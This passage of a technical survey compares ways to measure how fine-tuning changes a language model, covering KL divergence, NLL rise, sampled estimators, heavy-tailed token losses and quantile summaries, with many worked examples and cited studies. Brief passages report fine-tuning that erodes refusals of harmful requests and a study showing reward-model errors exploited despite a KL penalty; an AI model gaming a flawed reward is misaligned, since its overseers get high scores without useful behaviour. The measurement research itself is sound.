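The ratio of 149 reflects a real difference in behaviour. With thinking turned on, the models from forecastability training answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the directly trained models answered 0 to 9 normally. However, anyone who saw only the 0.0064 would conclude that forecastability training had barely changed the model, but 1.35 nats at the start of a reply is a large change.

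In further runs, Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of their method designed to change the model as little as possible. Which training task produced the larger KL depended on the token position where it was measured. At the first generated token, KL was 0.00046 after training on the password task and 0.00004 after training on toxic prompts. At the first token of the reply, it was 0.025 after the password task and 0.052 after toxic prompts. The two measurements used somewhat different sets of ordinary prompts, but that is unlikely to account for a reversal this large.

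Averaging KL divergence over every position avoids relying on an unrepresentative one, but it can hide a change that affects only a few. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. If 2% of positions have a KL divergence of 1 nat and the rest have zero, the mean is only 0.02 nats.

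Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) also restricted the vocabulary in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They measured KL on factual questions, using only the first predicted token. Because the pretrained model tended to start with common filler words, they kept only the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten. This removes from the measurement a change of format that has little to do with knowledge.

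Computing KL divergence over only part of the vocabulary can hide a large change in the output. Suppose the base model spreads 90% of its probability over a hundred filler words and 10% over ten place names, and fine-tuning reverses those shares without changing the proportions within each group. Forward KL is 1.76 nats over the full vocabulary, but zero over the ten place names alone once their probabilities are renormalized. The full-vocabulary figure is the better measure of change in the model's behaviour, while the restricted figure is better for its knowledge of places.

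### How KL relates to the rise in NLL

Let D be the true distribution of the next token in the test text after a given context. The fine-tuned model's expected NLL is −Σ D(w) ln p(w), and the base model's is −Σ D(w) ln p0(w). Subtracting one from the other gives

NLL rise = Σ D(w) ln p0(w) − Σ D(w) ln p(w).

Adding and subtracting Σ D(w) ln D(w) leaves the total unchanged and turns each half into a KL divergence:

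NLL rise = KL(D || p) − KL(D || p0).

So the rise measures how much further the fine-tuned model is from the text distribution D than the base model was. If the text is sampled from the base model, then D = p0, the second term is zero, and the rise equals forward KL. For any other text, the two measures can differ.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with p0 = (0.6, 0.4) and p = (0.4, 0.6). Forward KL is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or 0.081 nats. The rise in NLL depends on the text:

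| Text distribution D | NLL rise (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | −0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.162 | 0.081 |

With D = (0.5, 0.5), the base model overestimates the probability of the first token by as much as the fine-tuned model overestimates that of the second. Both have an expected NLL of 0.714 nats, so the loss does not change even though fine-tuning has changed which token the model ranks as more likely. With D = (0.7, 0.3), the first token is even more frequent in the text than the base model predicted, and expected NLL rises by twice the KL.

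The gap between the two measures has a simple form:

NLL rise − forward KL = Σ (D(w) − p0(w)) ln(p0(w) / p(w)).

Each term is the base model's error on a token multiplied by the amount fine-tuning raised that token's NLL. The rise in NLL is smaller than the KL when fine-tuning corrects the base model's errors, and larger when it makes them worse. A developer who measures both on the same human-written text can get some idea of whether fine-tuning moved the model's predictions towards the text or away from it.

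*MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as the rise in loss on the base model's own distribution, which by this identity is forward KL. Marek and colleagues derive the same result for text that the base model generates. The identity requires ordinary sampling from the model's full distribution. If the base model always chooses its most likely token, D puts all its weight on that token, and the rise in NLL on that text no longer equals forward KL.

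### Agreement with the base model

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Damjan Kalajdzievski made an early case for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model instead of the true text. He ran both models over Wikipedia articles and, at each position, calculated the fine-tuned model's NLL on the base model's top prediction instead of the article's token.

Held-out loss can miss changes caused by fine-tuning for three reasons. If the base model already predicts a text badly, it has little to forget there, and similarly high losses before and after fine-tuning can hide any change that does occur. If the new data helps with one part of the test text, better predictions there can cancel out worse ones elsewhere. And where the base model gave the true next token a low probability, fine-tuning may not shift that probability much, so the loss on that token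 misses changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B chat was fine-tuned on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, an instruction dataset. Accuracy on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the base model on just 67.2% of the questions.

Kalajdzievski interprets the other 32.8% as questions where the model's answer changed between right and wrong, but both models could have got some of them wrong in different ways. If no answers changed from one wrong option to another, the three percentages imply that about 17.5% of questions went from right to wrong and 15.4% from wrong to right. At the other extreme, 2.1% went from right to wrong, none improved, and 30.7% changed from one wrong answer to another. The example shows that the model changed much more than its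 accuracy did, but not how many correct answers it lost.

A more basic objection is that agreement penalises improvement. A model that answered every ARC question correctly would agree with this base model on only 54.1% of them, fewer than the fine-tuned model did. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, such as KL and the number of answers that flip between right and wrong. It studies compressed models, which are meant to replace the originals directly, so any flip is unwelcome. A developer who fine-tunes a model wants some of its answers to change, and a distance metric cannot distinguish those changes from damage.

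The comparison with the base model is easier to interpret when every change goes the same way. Kalajdzievski gave the models 50 harmful requests. The base model refused 32, and the model fine-tuned on OpenOrca refused 16 of those 32 and none of the others, so every change was from refusing to accepting.

### The top prediction compared with KL

Kalajdzievski describes his measure as very similar to KL, but using only the top prediction makes a difference. With p0 = (0.6, 0.4), the first token is the base model's top prediction, and three possible fine-tuned models score as follows:

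| Fine-tuned model | NLL on the base model's top token (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Reversed: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.916 | 0.081 |
| Sharpened: 0.9, 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

As Kalajdzievski points out, an unchanged model scores above zero because the base model does not give its own top prediction a probability of 1. Subtracting the base model's score would fix that. A more serious problem is that the sharpened model scores better than the unchanged one, even though it has moved further from the base model than the reversed model has. This could well happen in practice, since post-training often makes models overconfident. If the target is instead the base model's whole distribution, the cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the base model's entropy, so an unchanged model gets the lowest possible score. That score is still above zero, but the entropy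 is the same for every fine-tuned version, and subtracting it leaves forward KL.

KL is a poor guide to how often the top prediction changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For a given model and corpus, the share of top predictions that changed grew roughly as the square root of KL. This is because a small perturbation changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, but changes KL in proportion to the square of its size. The constant of proportionality between the share changed and the square root of KL varied about fourfold across models and corpora. At a mean KL of 0.01 nats, its lowest and highest values correspond to 1.3% and 5.7% of top predictions changing.

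Most of the difference between corpora comes from averaging KL over tokens. On grade-school mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the KL, and a large KL at one position can change only one top prediction. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked the share of changed predictions much more consistently. That share was typically 1.05 times the total variation, whatever the model or corpus. This ratio may not hold for fine-tuned models. Felicio found that compression narrows the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it widens it, whereas fine-tuning pushes probabilities towards particular answers.

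### Exact sums and sampled estimates

KL at a single position is easy to calculate exactly because each model outputs its full distribution. The main difficulty is storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a million tokens of text produce 150 billion probabilities per model, so it is more practical to run both models side by side or keep only the largest probabilities. Felicio kept the original model's 64 most likely tokens and merged the rest into one group. KL over the full vocabulary was typically 0.3% higher. The underestimate could be larger for a fine-tuned model that has learned tokens the base model gave very low probability, because merging them would hide changes in their individual probabilities.

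Computing the KL divergence exactly for whole texts requires summing over every possible text, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The simplest estimate draws texts from the first of the two models and averages the log ratio of their probabilities. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL never is. In the two-token case, a token sampled from the base model gives +0.405 nats with probability 0.6 and −0.405 with probability 0.4. The mean is 0.081 and the standard deviation is 0.397, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean takes about 2,400 independent samples.

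Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. Applied to KL, it works like this:

1. Sample a text from the first model.
2. At each position, calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, given the text so far.
3. Add these values over the text, and average over the sampled texts.

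Summing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled sequence gives an estimate of the sequence-level KL that, by the chain rule, is correct on average. The estimate is never negative, because each term is an exact KL. Its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate, which uses only the log-probability ratios of the sampled tokens. The only remaining randomness comes from which contexts are sampled. The sum takes little extra computation because the models have already computed the distributions.

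To test their estimator, Amini and colleagues trained the GPT-2 review model to write positive reviews, then estimated reverse KL from 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The mean estimate was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the simple estimator and 0.11 for theirs. That is about half the variance, roughly the same improvement as doubling the number of samples.

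A third estimator, from John Schulman, is common in reinforcement learning code. It averages r − 1 − ln r, where r is the second model's probability for the sampled text divided by the first model's. It is also never negative and works very well when the models are close. In the two-token case, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.397 to 0.011.

However, this estimator can fail badly when the models are far apart. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a certain review once in 2,000 attempts, and the base model would write it half the time. Then r is 1,000, and that one sample contributes 992 nats. In Amini and colleagues' test, the estimator had a mean of 6.28 instead of 6.76 and a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the low mean to numerical instability and the spread to rare negative reviews to which the original model assigned much higher probability.

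*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that a variance-reduced estimate had lower error than the simple one in a small simulated problem. This is compatible with the less favorable GPT-2 result if the simulated distributions were closer together than those of the two GPT-2 models.

According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the simple estimate and Schulman's are the most common in reinforcement learning of language models, where they estimate reverse KL. A KL curve in a paper on such training is probably a sampled estimate, so a small difference between two curves may be noise. Forward KL can be estimated in the same ways on text generated by the base model. Marek and colleagues note that the NLL on such text has the same expected gradient as KL over the full vocabulary, but is noisier because it uses only the sampled token at each position.

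### How large a KL is normal

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) measures typical KL divergences between public models, including 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. It uses 10,000 passages from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes each, and reports KL in bits per byte. In the table, "type" means a model family such as Llama 3 or Mistral.

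| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) | Mean KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base and fine-tuned model | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 | 5.3 |

So the median fine-tuned model is closer to its base than two random models of the same type are to each other. The mean is almost four times the median, so a minority of fine-tuned models must be very far from their bases.

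These figures are approximations. Calculating KL directly for every pair would mean sampling text from each model, so Kishino and colleagues use a shortcut that Oyama and colleagues introduced in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025). Each model computes the log-likelihood of the same passages once. For any two models, the estimated KL is half the variance, across passages, of the difference between their log-likelihoods. The formula assumes that both models are close to the distribution the passages came from.

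Half the variance of the log-likelihood difference approximates the KL divergence well when the models differ only slightly. In the two-token case with D = (0.5, 0.5), the log-likelihood difference is +0.405 or −0.405 with equal probability, and half its variance is 0.082, almost equal to the true KL of 0.081. The mean difference, which is the NLL rise, is zero, so the estimate detects a change that the mean loss misses. However, if fine-tuning raised the NLL of every passage by exactly 50 nats, the estimated KL would be zero because the difference would have no variance. The estimate is also the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish forward from reverse KL.

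For real models the absolute values look too high. A median of 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats per passage, which implies a standard deviation of 23 nats in the log-likelihood difference. The argument for small differences does not cover differences that large. The quantization figure of 0.44 bits per byte gives a rough check, because quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) usually changes a model very little at 8 bits. At four bytes per token, that figure is about 1.2 nats per token. Felicio summed over the vocabulary at each token and found less than about 0.25 nats for simple rounding to between 5 and 8 bits, and a median of 0.108 nats at 4 bits.

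The models, text and quantization methods differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the shortcut overstates KL. This may be because it works on whole passages. If a change shifts every token of a passage in the same direction, the variance grows with the square of the passage's length, while KL grows only in proportion to the length. The choice of passages is a less likely cause, because a second random sample from the Pile gave almost the same relative distances between checkpoints of one model. The order of the settings is probably more reliable than the values, and 0.40 bits per byte is not a suitable benchmark for a KL calculated token by token.

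## Why a few tokens can dominate the average

A handful of tokens can supply nearly all of an NLL rise or a KL divergence, because both are averages and a single token can add ten nats or more. Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning lowers the NLL of 990 of them by 0.01 nats each and cuts the probability of the other ten from 0.05 to 0.000001. The NLL of each of those ten rises by ln(0.05/0.000001), or 10.82 nats, so

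mean change = (10 × 10.82 − 990 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.098 nats.

Perplexity is 10% higher, although the model predicts 99% of the tokens slightly better than before and the median token's loss has fallen by 0.01 nats.

A model whose NLL rose by 0.098 nats on every token would have the same mean, but it would be slightly worse at predicting every token. The model with ten large losses almost never produces ten particular tokens in their contexts anymore; each used to come up once in 20 attempts and now comes up once in a million. A distribution like this, in which rare, very large values account for much of the mean, has a heavy tail.

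### Rare losses and sample size

A test sample can easily contain none of the few tokens with large losses. If such losses occur at a rate of one token in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens has a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, chance of containing none. Another 37% of samples contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more.

At 10.82 nats each, these losses add about 0.001 nats to the true mean. That is negligible next to the 0.354 nats of OLMo-2 7B Instruct, but half of a drift of 0.002 nats. A sample without any of these tokens also looks more precise than it is, because it lacks the large values that would widen its confidence interval. If a sample of 10,000 tokens contains no large loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because 5% of samples that size would contain none even at that rate.

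Large losses are easier to measure when they are more frequent. In the opening example, one token in 100 has a large loss, so a sample of 1,000 contains ten on average, give or take about three. The standard error of the mean is then 0.034 nats, a third of the rise. With a million tokens it falls to 0.001. However, large losses may cluster. If they occur 100 at a time in the same documents, a million tokens contain only about 100 independent clusters, and the standard error is ten times larger.

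Computing KL over the whole vocabulary solves part of this problem. Suppose the base model gives a certain word a probability of 0.0001 at every position, and fine-tuning reduces that probability to almost zero. The word appears only about once in 10,000 sampled tokens, but the exact sum includes it at every position. If the change occurs only after one kind of opening in 10,000, however, the exact sum at other positions doesn't include it. The estimator of Amini and colleagues can also miss such contexts because it samples them.

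### Why large changes are mostly losses

On text sampled from the base model, large improvements are necessarily rare, while large losses need not be. Let r = p(w)/p0(w) be the ratio by which fine-tuning changes the probability of a sampled token w. Its average over tokens drawn from p0 is

Σ p0(w) × p(w)/p0(w) = Σ p(w) ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches any value a with probability at most 1/a. Setting a = exp(t) gives

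P( ln(p/p0) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−t).

An improvement of 5 nats can therefore occur at no more than 0.7% of tokens, and one of 10 nats at no more than 0.005%. This is because a model can multiply a token's probability by 100 only if that probability was at most 0.01, and the base model seldom generates such a token.

By the same argument, improvements can offset only a limited amount of loss on the base model's own text. If a share q of the tokens improve, the average of r over them is at most 1/q, so they improve by at most ln(1/q) nats on average. They therefore lower the overall average by at most q ln(1/q) nats, which peaks at 0.37 nats when q is about 0.37.

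The size of a loss, ln(p0/p), has no similar limit. A token with a base probability of 0.05 appears on average in one of every 20 draws from the base model, whether the fine-tuned model gives it a probability of 0.01 or 10^−30. The average of p0/p over base samples is Σ p0(w)²/p(w), which grows without limit as p(w) approaches zero.

The probability of a large raw NLL also has an exponential bound when a model scores its own samples. For the NLL to reach t, the model must have drawn a token with a probability of exp(−t) or less. In a vocabulary of V tokens, the total probability of such tokens is at most V exp(−t). With 150,000 tokens, the bound is uninformative below 11.9 nats, but it limits values of 20 nats or more to 0.03% of tokens. The bound does not apply when a model scores text from another source, because that text may often contain tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability.

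On human-written text, changes in per-token NLL can have heavy tails in both directions. If a specialist term follows a phrase 10% of the time, and fine-tuning raises its probability from 0.000001 to 0.1, NLL falls by 11.5 nats each time the term appears. Human text can also contain words that both models would almost never generate. If fine-tuning lowers such a word's probability from 0.000001 to 0.00000000002, NLL rises by 10.82 nats, the same as for a drop from 0.05 to 0.000001, although only the second drop removes a word the base model used to generate with any regularity. Forward KL weights each token by its base probability, so the first drop, which no one would notice in the model's output, adds almost nothing to it.

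### The tail in forward and reverse KL

The direction of the KL divergence determines how much it is affected by a token whose probability falls towards zero. In the table, the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuning pushes the less likely one towards zero. The table also includes total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of KL, for comparison.

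| Fine-tuned probability of the less likely token | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 0.000000000001 | 2.44 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

Between the last two rows, forward KL more than doubles while the other three measures stay the same. The less likely token appears once in ten draws from the base model but almost never in text from the fine-tuned model. When fine-tuning instead favours tokens to which the base model gave almost no probability, reverse KL has the heavy tail.

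Reverse KL is also a common penalty in reinforcement learning, where "heavy tail" often refers to a different problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives one garbled text a score of 10,000. The base model writes that text once in a billion attempts, and training raises the rate to once in 100. The average reward goes up by 100, but reverse KL over whole texts is only 0.15 nats.

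Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward error has a heavy tail, some models can get arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. When the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal model become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Their result concerns which texts a faulty reward scores too highly, so a more robust average of the KL would not remove the problem.

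### Quantiles from compressed models

Developers of compressed models already look beyond the mean. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* guide describes a tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, that compares a quantized model with the original token by token. It reports percentiles of KL and of the change in the correct token's probability. For Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2, the changes in probability were:

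| Change in probability of the correct token (percentage points) | About 6 bits per weight | About 4 bits | About 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1st percentile | −16.6 | −56.1 | −98.9 |
| 1st percentile | −6.8 | −19.6 | −87.2 |
| Median | 0.0 | −0.02 | −2.5 |
| Mean | −0.01 | −0.60 | −9.1 |
| 99th percentile | 6.4 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| 99.9th percentile | 13.6 | 27.1 | 50.0 |

The guide treats symmetric percentiles as noise and a longer lower tail as real damage. At 6 bits the two tails nearly match. At 4 bits the mean loss is about 25 times the median loss, so looking only at the median would suggest that compression had almost no effect.

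Even these percentiles can miss a heavy tail in nats. If a token's probability drops from 0.05 to 0.000001 or from 0.55 to 0.50, the change is about five percentage points either way, but the first drop raises the token's NLL by 10.82 nats and the second by 0.095.

Percentiles of KL don't have this weakness. The guide gives them for Llama 3 8B stored in two 16-bit formats, which should be almost identical. The median KL was 0.000013 nats, the mean 0.000025, the 99th percentile 0.000222 and the maximum 0.0122, nearly 500 times the mean. The top 1% of tokens therefore accounted for at least 8.8% of the total KL, even though the difference between the formats is harmless.

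The guide lists the 99th percentile twice. One of the two should be the 90th, according to the llama.cpp code fix *fix KLD percentile output*. The guide also lists a minimum KL of −0.000059, which must be numerical error because true KL is never negative. Its error bars on the mean assume that KL per token follows a normal distribution, but these percentiles clearly show that it doesn't. With enough independent tokens, the distribution of the mean would still be close to normal, but tokens from the same document are not independent.

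A developer could also use this procedure to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version, rather than a compressed copy, if both use the same tokenizer. This involves recording the base model's logits, which take up about 37 GiB for Llama 3 on this test set.

### Evidence from fine-tuning

No study seems to have published quantiles of the per-token change in NLL on out-of-distribution text after fine-tuning. Yang reports only means for the 14 comparisons. Yang's public archive contains the loss on each document, so others could calculate how evenly the rise is spread across documents, but not across tokens.

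The closest evidence on drift comes from *Sparse but Critical*, which found near-zero divergence at over 83% of token positions after RL with DAPO and at over 98% after RL with SimpleRL, a more constrained method. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. In a comparison of two DAPO settings on a smaller model, the more restrictive setting changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more, so a training constraint can concentrate drift in fewer positions.

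Those figures do not describe a heavy tail in KL. The researchers chose Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so extreme values cannot dominate the average. They also compared only the tokens likely enough for the models to sample, and used answers the trained models had written to competition problems. Each choice makes it harder to detect tokens whose probability training had reduced to almost zero. The results show that changes from RL can be sparse, but they do not show how large those changes are in nats or whether the same pattern appears in unrelated text.

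*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on each training token for four models given supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions that either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b wrote for about 500,000 mathematics problems. With the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats before training and about 75% did afterwards, when the mean loss was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 nats. Those 75% can contribute at most 0.075 nats to the mean, so the remaining quarter must supply at least 62% of it.

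The number of easy tokens also affected comparisons between the two datasets. Training loss ended much higher on the gpt-oss solutions, at about 0.6 nats, but the models trained on them did better in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.5% accuracy with the gpt-oss solutions, against 29.5% with the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Li and colleagues found that words that mark a step in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus", had similar average losses in both datasets, but the DeepSeek-R1 solutions contained more tokens with almost no loss. Because these losses were measured on the training data, they show that tokens can contribute unevenly to mean loss, but they don't show that forgetting is uneven.

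*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) measured how unevenly damage spreads when the change to the model is known exactly. The experiment removed information from the final internal state of ten models, at one position in each of 1,024 documents, along the directions that have the least effect on the logits overall. Loss rose several times as much as after random changes of the same length, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of that excess. Only 47–68% of documents showed a larger total change in the prediction than after a random change. Fine-tuning changes far more than the final state, but the experiment shows that the same kind of intervention can badly damage some predictions and leave many others nearly intact.

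Differences between software packages can produce a tail even without any training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares the probabilities that the training and text-generation software give to the same tokens. Across about 12 million tokens each, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these absolute shifts in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

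| Model type | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 2.04 |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The actual 99.9th percentiles are about twice those of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, which would be about 0.33 for the dense model and 0.97 for the mixture of experts. A shift of 2.04 in the wrong direction raises the NLL by about 1.5 nats for a token with probability 0.5, but by only 0.007 nats for a token with probability 0.999. Researchers measuring forgetting should therefore run the base and fine-tuned models in the same software at the same precision.

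### A case where extreme tokens hardly mattered

A few tokens can have extreme values without having much effect. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) trained a model to answer health questions by imitating a copy of itself that could see the grading criteria. The training loss was the reverse KL between the two at each token, capped at 5 nats so that a few extreme tokens could not dominate the updates.

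Removing the cap changed the test score from 0.203 to 0.199 with LoRA and from 0.205 to 0.219 with full fine-tuning. The standard error was at most 0.008, and each version had only one training run, so there is little sign that the cap helped.

One explanation is that few tokens ever reached 5 nats. Before training, mean KL on the model's own answers was 0.373 nats. Because KL is never negative, no more than 7.5% of positions could have been above 5 nats, and the true share was probably much smaller. KL also varied by position. It averaged 0.326 nats over the middle 80% of each answer, which implies an average of about 0.56 across the first and last tenths. *Sparse but Critical* found the largest divergences near the start of answers and a smaller increase towards the end.

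The experiment is a good reason not to assume that every KL average has a harmful tail of extreme tokens. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because it compares one model under two prompts and tests how extreme tokens affect training. The model's own answers to health questions would not include old text that it has stopped writing.

### When the mean and median disagree

The clearest fine-tuning example comes from Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 120 invented facts with LoRA, using 20 phrasings of each question for training and 10 for testing. Up to the fifth pass over the data, or epoch, every measure improved. After that they diverged:

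| Measure on the test questions | Epoch 5 | Epoch 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Median NLL (nats) | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
| 95th percentile of NLL (nats) | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Mean NLL (nats) | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Wrong answers, most likely token each time (%) | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| Wrong answers, random sampling (%) | 15.0 | 17.6 |

Mean NLL rose by 60%, but the share of wrong answers rose by less than three percentage points. Across all 12 epochs, median NLL had a correlation of 0.84 with wrong answers under the most-likely-token method, compared with 0.27 for mean NLL. Guo and colleagues conclude that the median tracks the model's performance more closely.

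That conclusion overstates how well the median tracked errors in the later epochs. Much of the median's correlation with errors must come from the early epochs, when everything improved together. From epoch 5, errors increased by about a fifth, but the median didn't reflect this decline because it was already close to zero and had almost no room to move. The mean exaggerated the decline. The 95th percentile did rise, though the 99th had almost no correlation with errors over the whole run.

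Their other main experiment deliberately changed the tail. They trained small story-writing models to imitate a teacher model of the same size, using either the teacher's full next-token distribution or only its five most likely tokens. Using only the top five tokens lowered median NLL from 0.632 to 0.525 nats, but raised the 95th percentile from 5.73 to 7.82 and the mean from 1.489 to 1.708. Another language model rated the five-token version's stories 2.06 out of 5 and the full-distribution version's 1.92.

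However, the judge could only read what each model wrote. A model seldom writes a word to which it assigns almost no probability, so its own stories are a poor test of what it can no longer write. The median may be the better guide for choosing a story generator, but the missing words are part of the damage that a measure of forgetting should capture.

The mean and median agreed on which of two models was better in 96% of pairs among 18 checkpoints trained without imitation, which differed only in size, learning rate and length of training. They agreed in 51% of pairs among the imitation-trained models and 18% across the epochs of fact learning. Calculating both takes little compute, and a disagreement is a sign that the shape of the distribution has changed.

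### Choosing a summary

No single robust summary can replace the mean, because each either discards real losses or measures something else. The table shows several of these summaries for the 1,000 tokens in the opening example and for a model whose NLL rises by 0.098 nats on every token.

| Summary of the change in NLL | Ten large losses | Same rise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (nats) | 0.098 | 0.098 |
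| Median (nats) | −0.010 | 0.098 |
| 99.5th percentile (nats) | 10.82 | 0.098 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 1% (nats) | −0.010 | 0.098 |
| Mean with rises capped at 5 nats | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| Mean with rises capped at 1 nat | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| Share of all rises from the top 1% of tokens | 100% | 1% |

The median is useful for describing what happened to a typical token, but it cannot reflect damage to fewer than half of the tokens. *CardioLM* (2026), a set of small models for cardiology, reports the median and geometric mean of perplexity per document because the ordinary mean is sensitive to a heavy right tail. The geometric mean of perplexity is the exponential of the mean log loss, so averaging in nats already includes this correction. It reduces the influence of extreme documents but does not address any tail that remains in nats.

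Upper quantiles show how bad the worst tokens are, but they can jump when the number of tokens with large losses changes slightly. The example has ten such tokens. With nine, the 99th percentile would be an improvement of 0.01 nats, and with 11 it would be a loss of 10.82 nats. Reporting several quantiles makes such a jump visible.

Trimming removes the most affected tokens, which in the example makes a decline look like an improvement. Capping keeps them but limits how much each can count, so the result depends on the cap. With a cap of 1 nat, the average rise almost vanishes, and with any cap below 0.99 nats it becomes negative. Either method can be reasonable if the extreme values are errors, such as corrupted characters in the test text, but identifying and removing those errors directly is better.

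*Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) finds that a few extreme tokens often dominate perplexity on source code, and that many of them may be rare names. Capping at the 80th percentile reduced the typical ratio of an upper percentile to the median from about 75 to less than 4. Whether such tokens are noise depends on the purpose of the measurement. A rare name may be a poor indicator of how hard code is for a person to read, but in a test of forgetting it could be what the model has lost.

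Bounded distances such as total variation barely distinguish a token that has become unlikely from one that has become practically impossible, if both had the same base probability. That difference matters to someone who samples many answers. Keeping only the most likely tokens, as Ye and colleagues did, can remove the same information before any distance is calculated. Felicio's results on compressed models suggest that total variation is still a good guide to how often the top prediction changes.

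The share of the total from the top 1% of tokens measures concentration. It works well for KL, where no value is negative. For the NLL rise, tokens that improve reduce the total, so the top 1% in the example account for 110% of the net change, and the share becomes meaningless as the net change approaches zero. Reporting rises and falls separately avoids this problem. In the example, rises add 0.108 nats per token and falls subtract 0.010, which gives the mean rise of 0.098.

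Common tokens can also account for a large share of the loss. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its total loss. These were mostly tokens with a low average loss that occur often enough for their losses to add up. Trimming the largest individual losses would leave most of their contribution.

Resampling whole documents is the least misleading of these methods because it keeps the mean and estimates its uncertainty. If a single document among 500 contains all the large losses, about 37% of the resamples leave it out, and the resulting interval is very wide, which correctly shows that the mean is uncertain. But if no document in the sample contains a large loss, resampling cannot reveal one. The only remedy is to test more text, preferably of the kinds the fine-tuning is most likely to have affected.

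## Which training tokens cause forgetting, and which tokens suffer it

Fine-tuning raises the loss on old text when it moves the weights in a direction that makes that text less probable. For a small update, calculus gives the size of the rise. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new data, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let g_old be the gradient of the loss on held-out text. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_new, so

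change in held-out loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new).

The effect of a small training step on held-out loss depends on the dot product of the new-data gradient, g_new, and the held-out gradient, g_old. If g_new = (2, 1) and g_old = (1, −3), the dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step with learning rate η = 0.01 raises held-out loss by about 0.01. If the dot product is positive, learning the new data also lowers loss on the old text.

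This is a first-order approximation, because it treats the loss as a straight line near the current weights. It misses the start of any rise in forward KL. On text sampled from the base model, the average gradient at the base model's weights is exactly zero, since no other model predicts that text better on average. Individual tokens still become more or less likely, but their changes cancel. The KL comes from the curvature of the loss instead:

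forward KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ.

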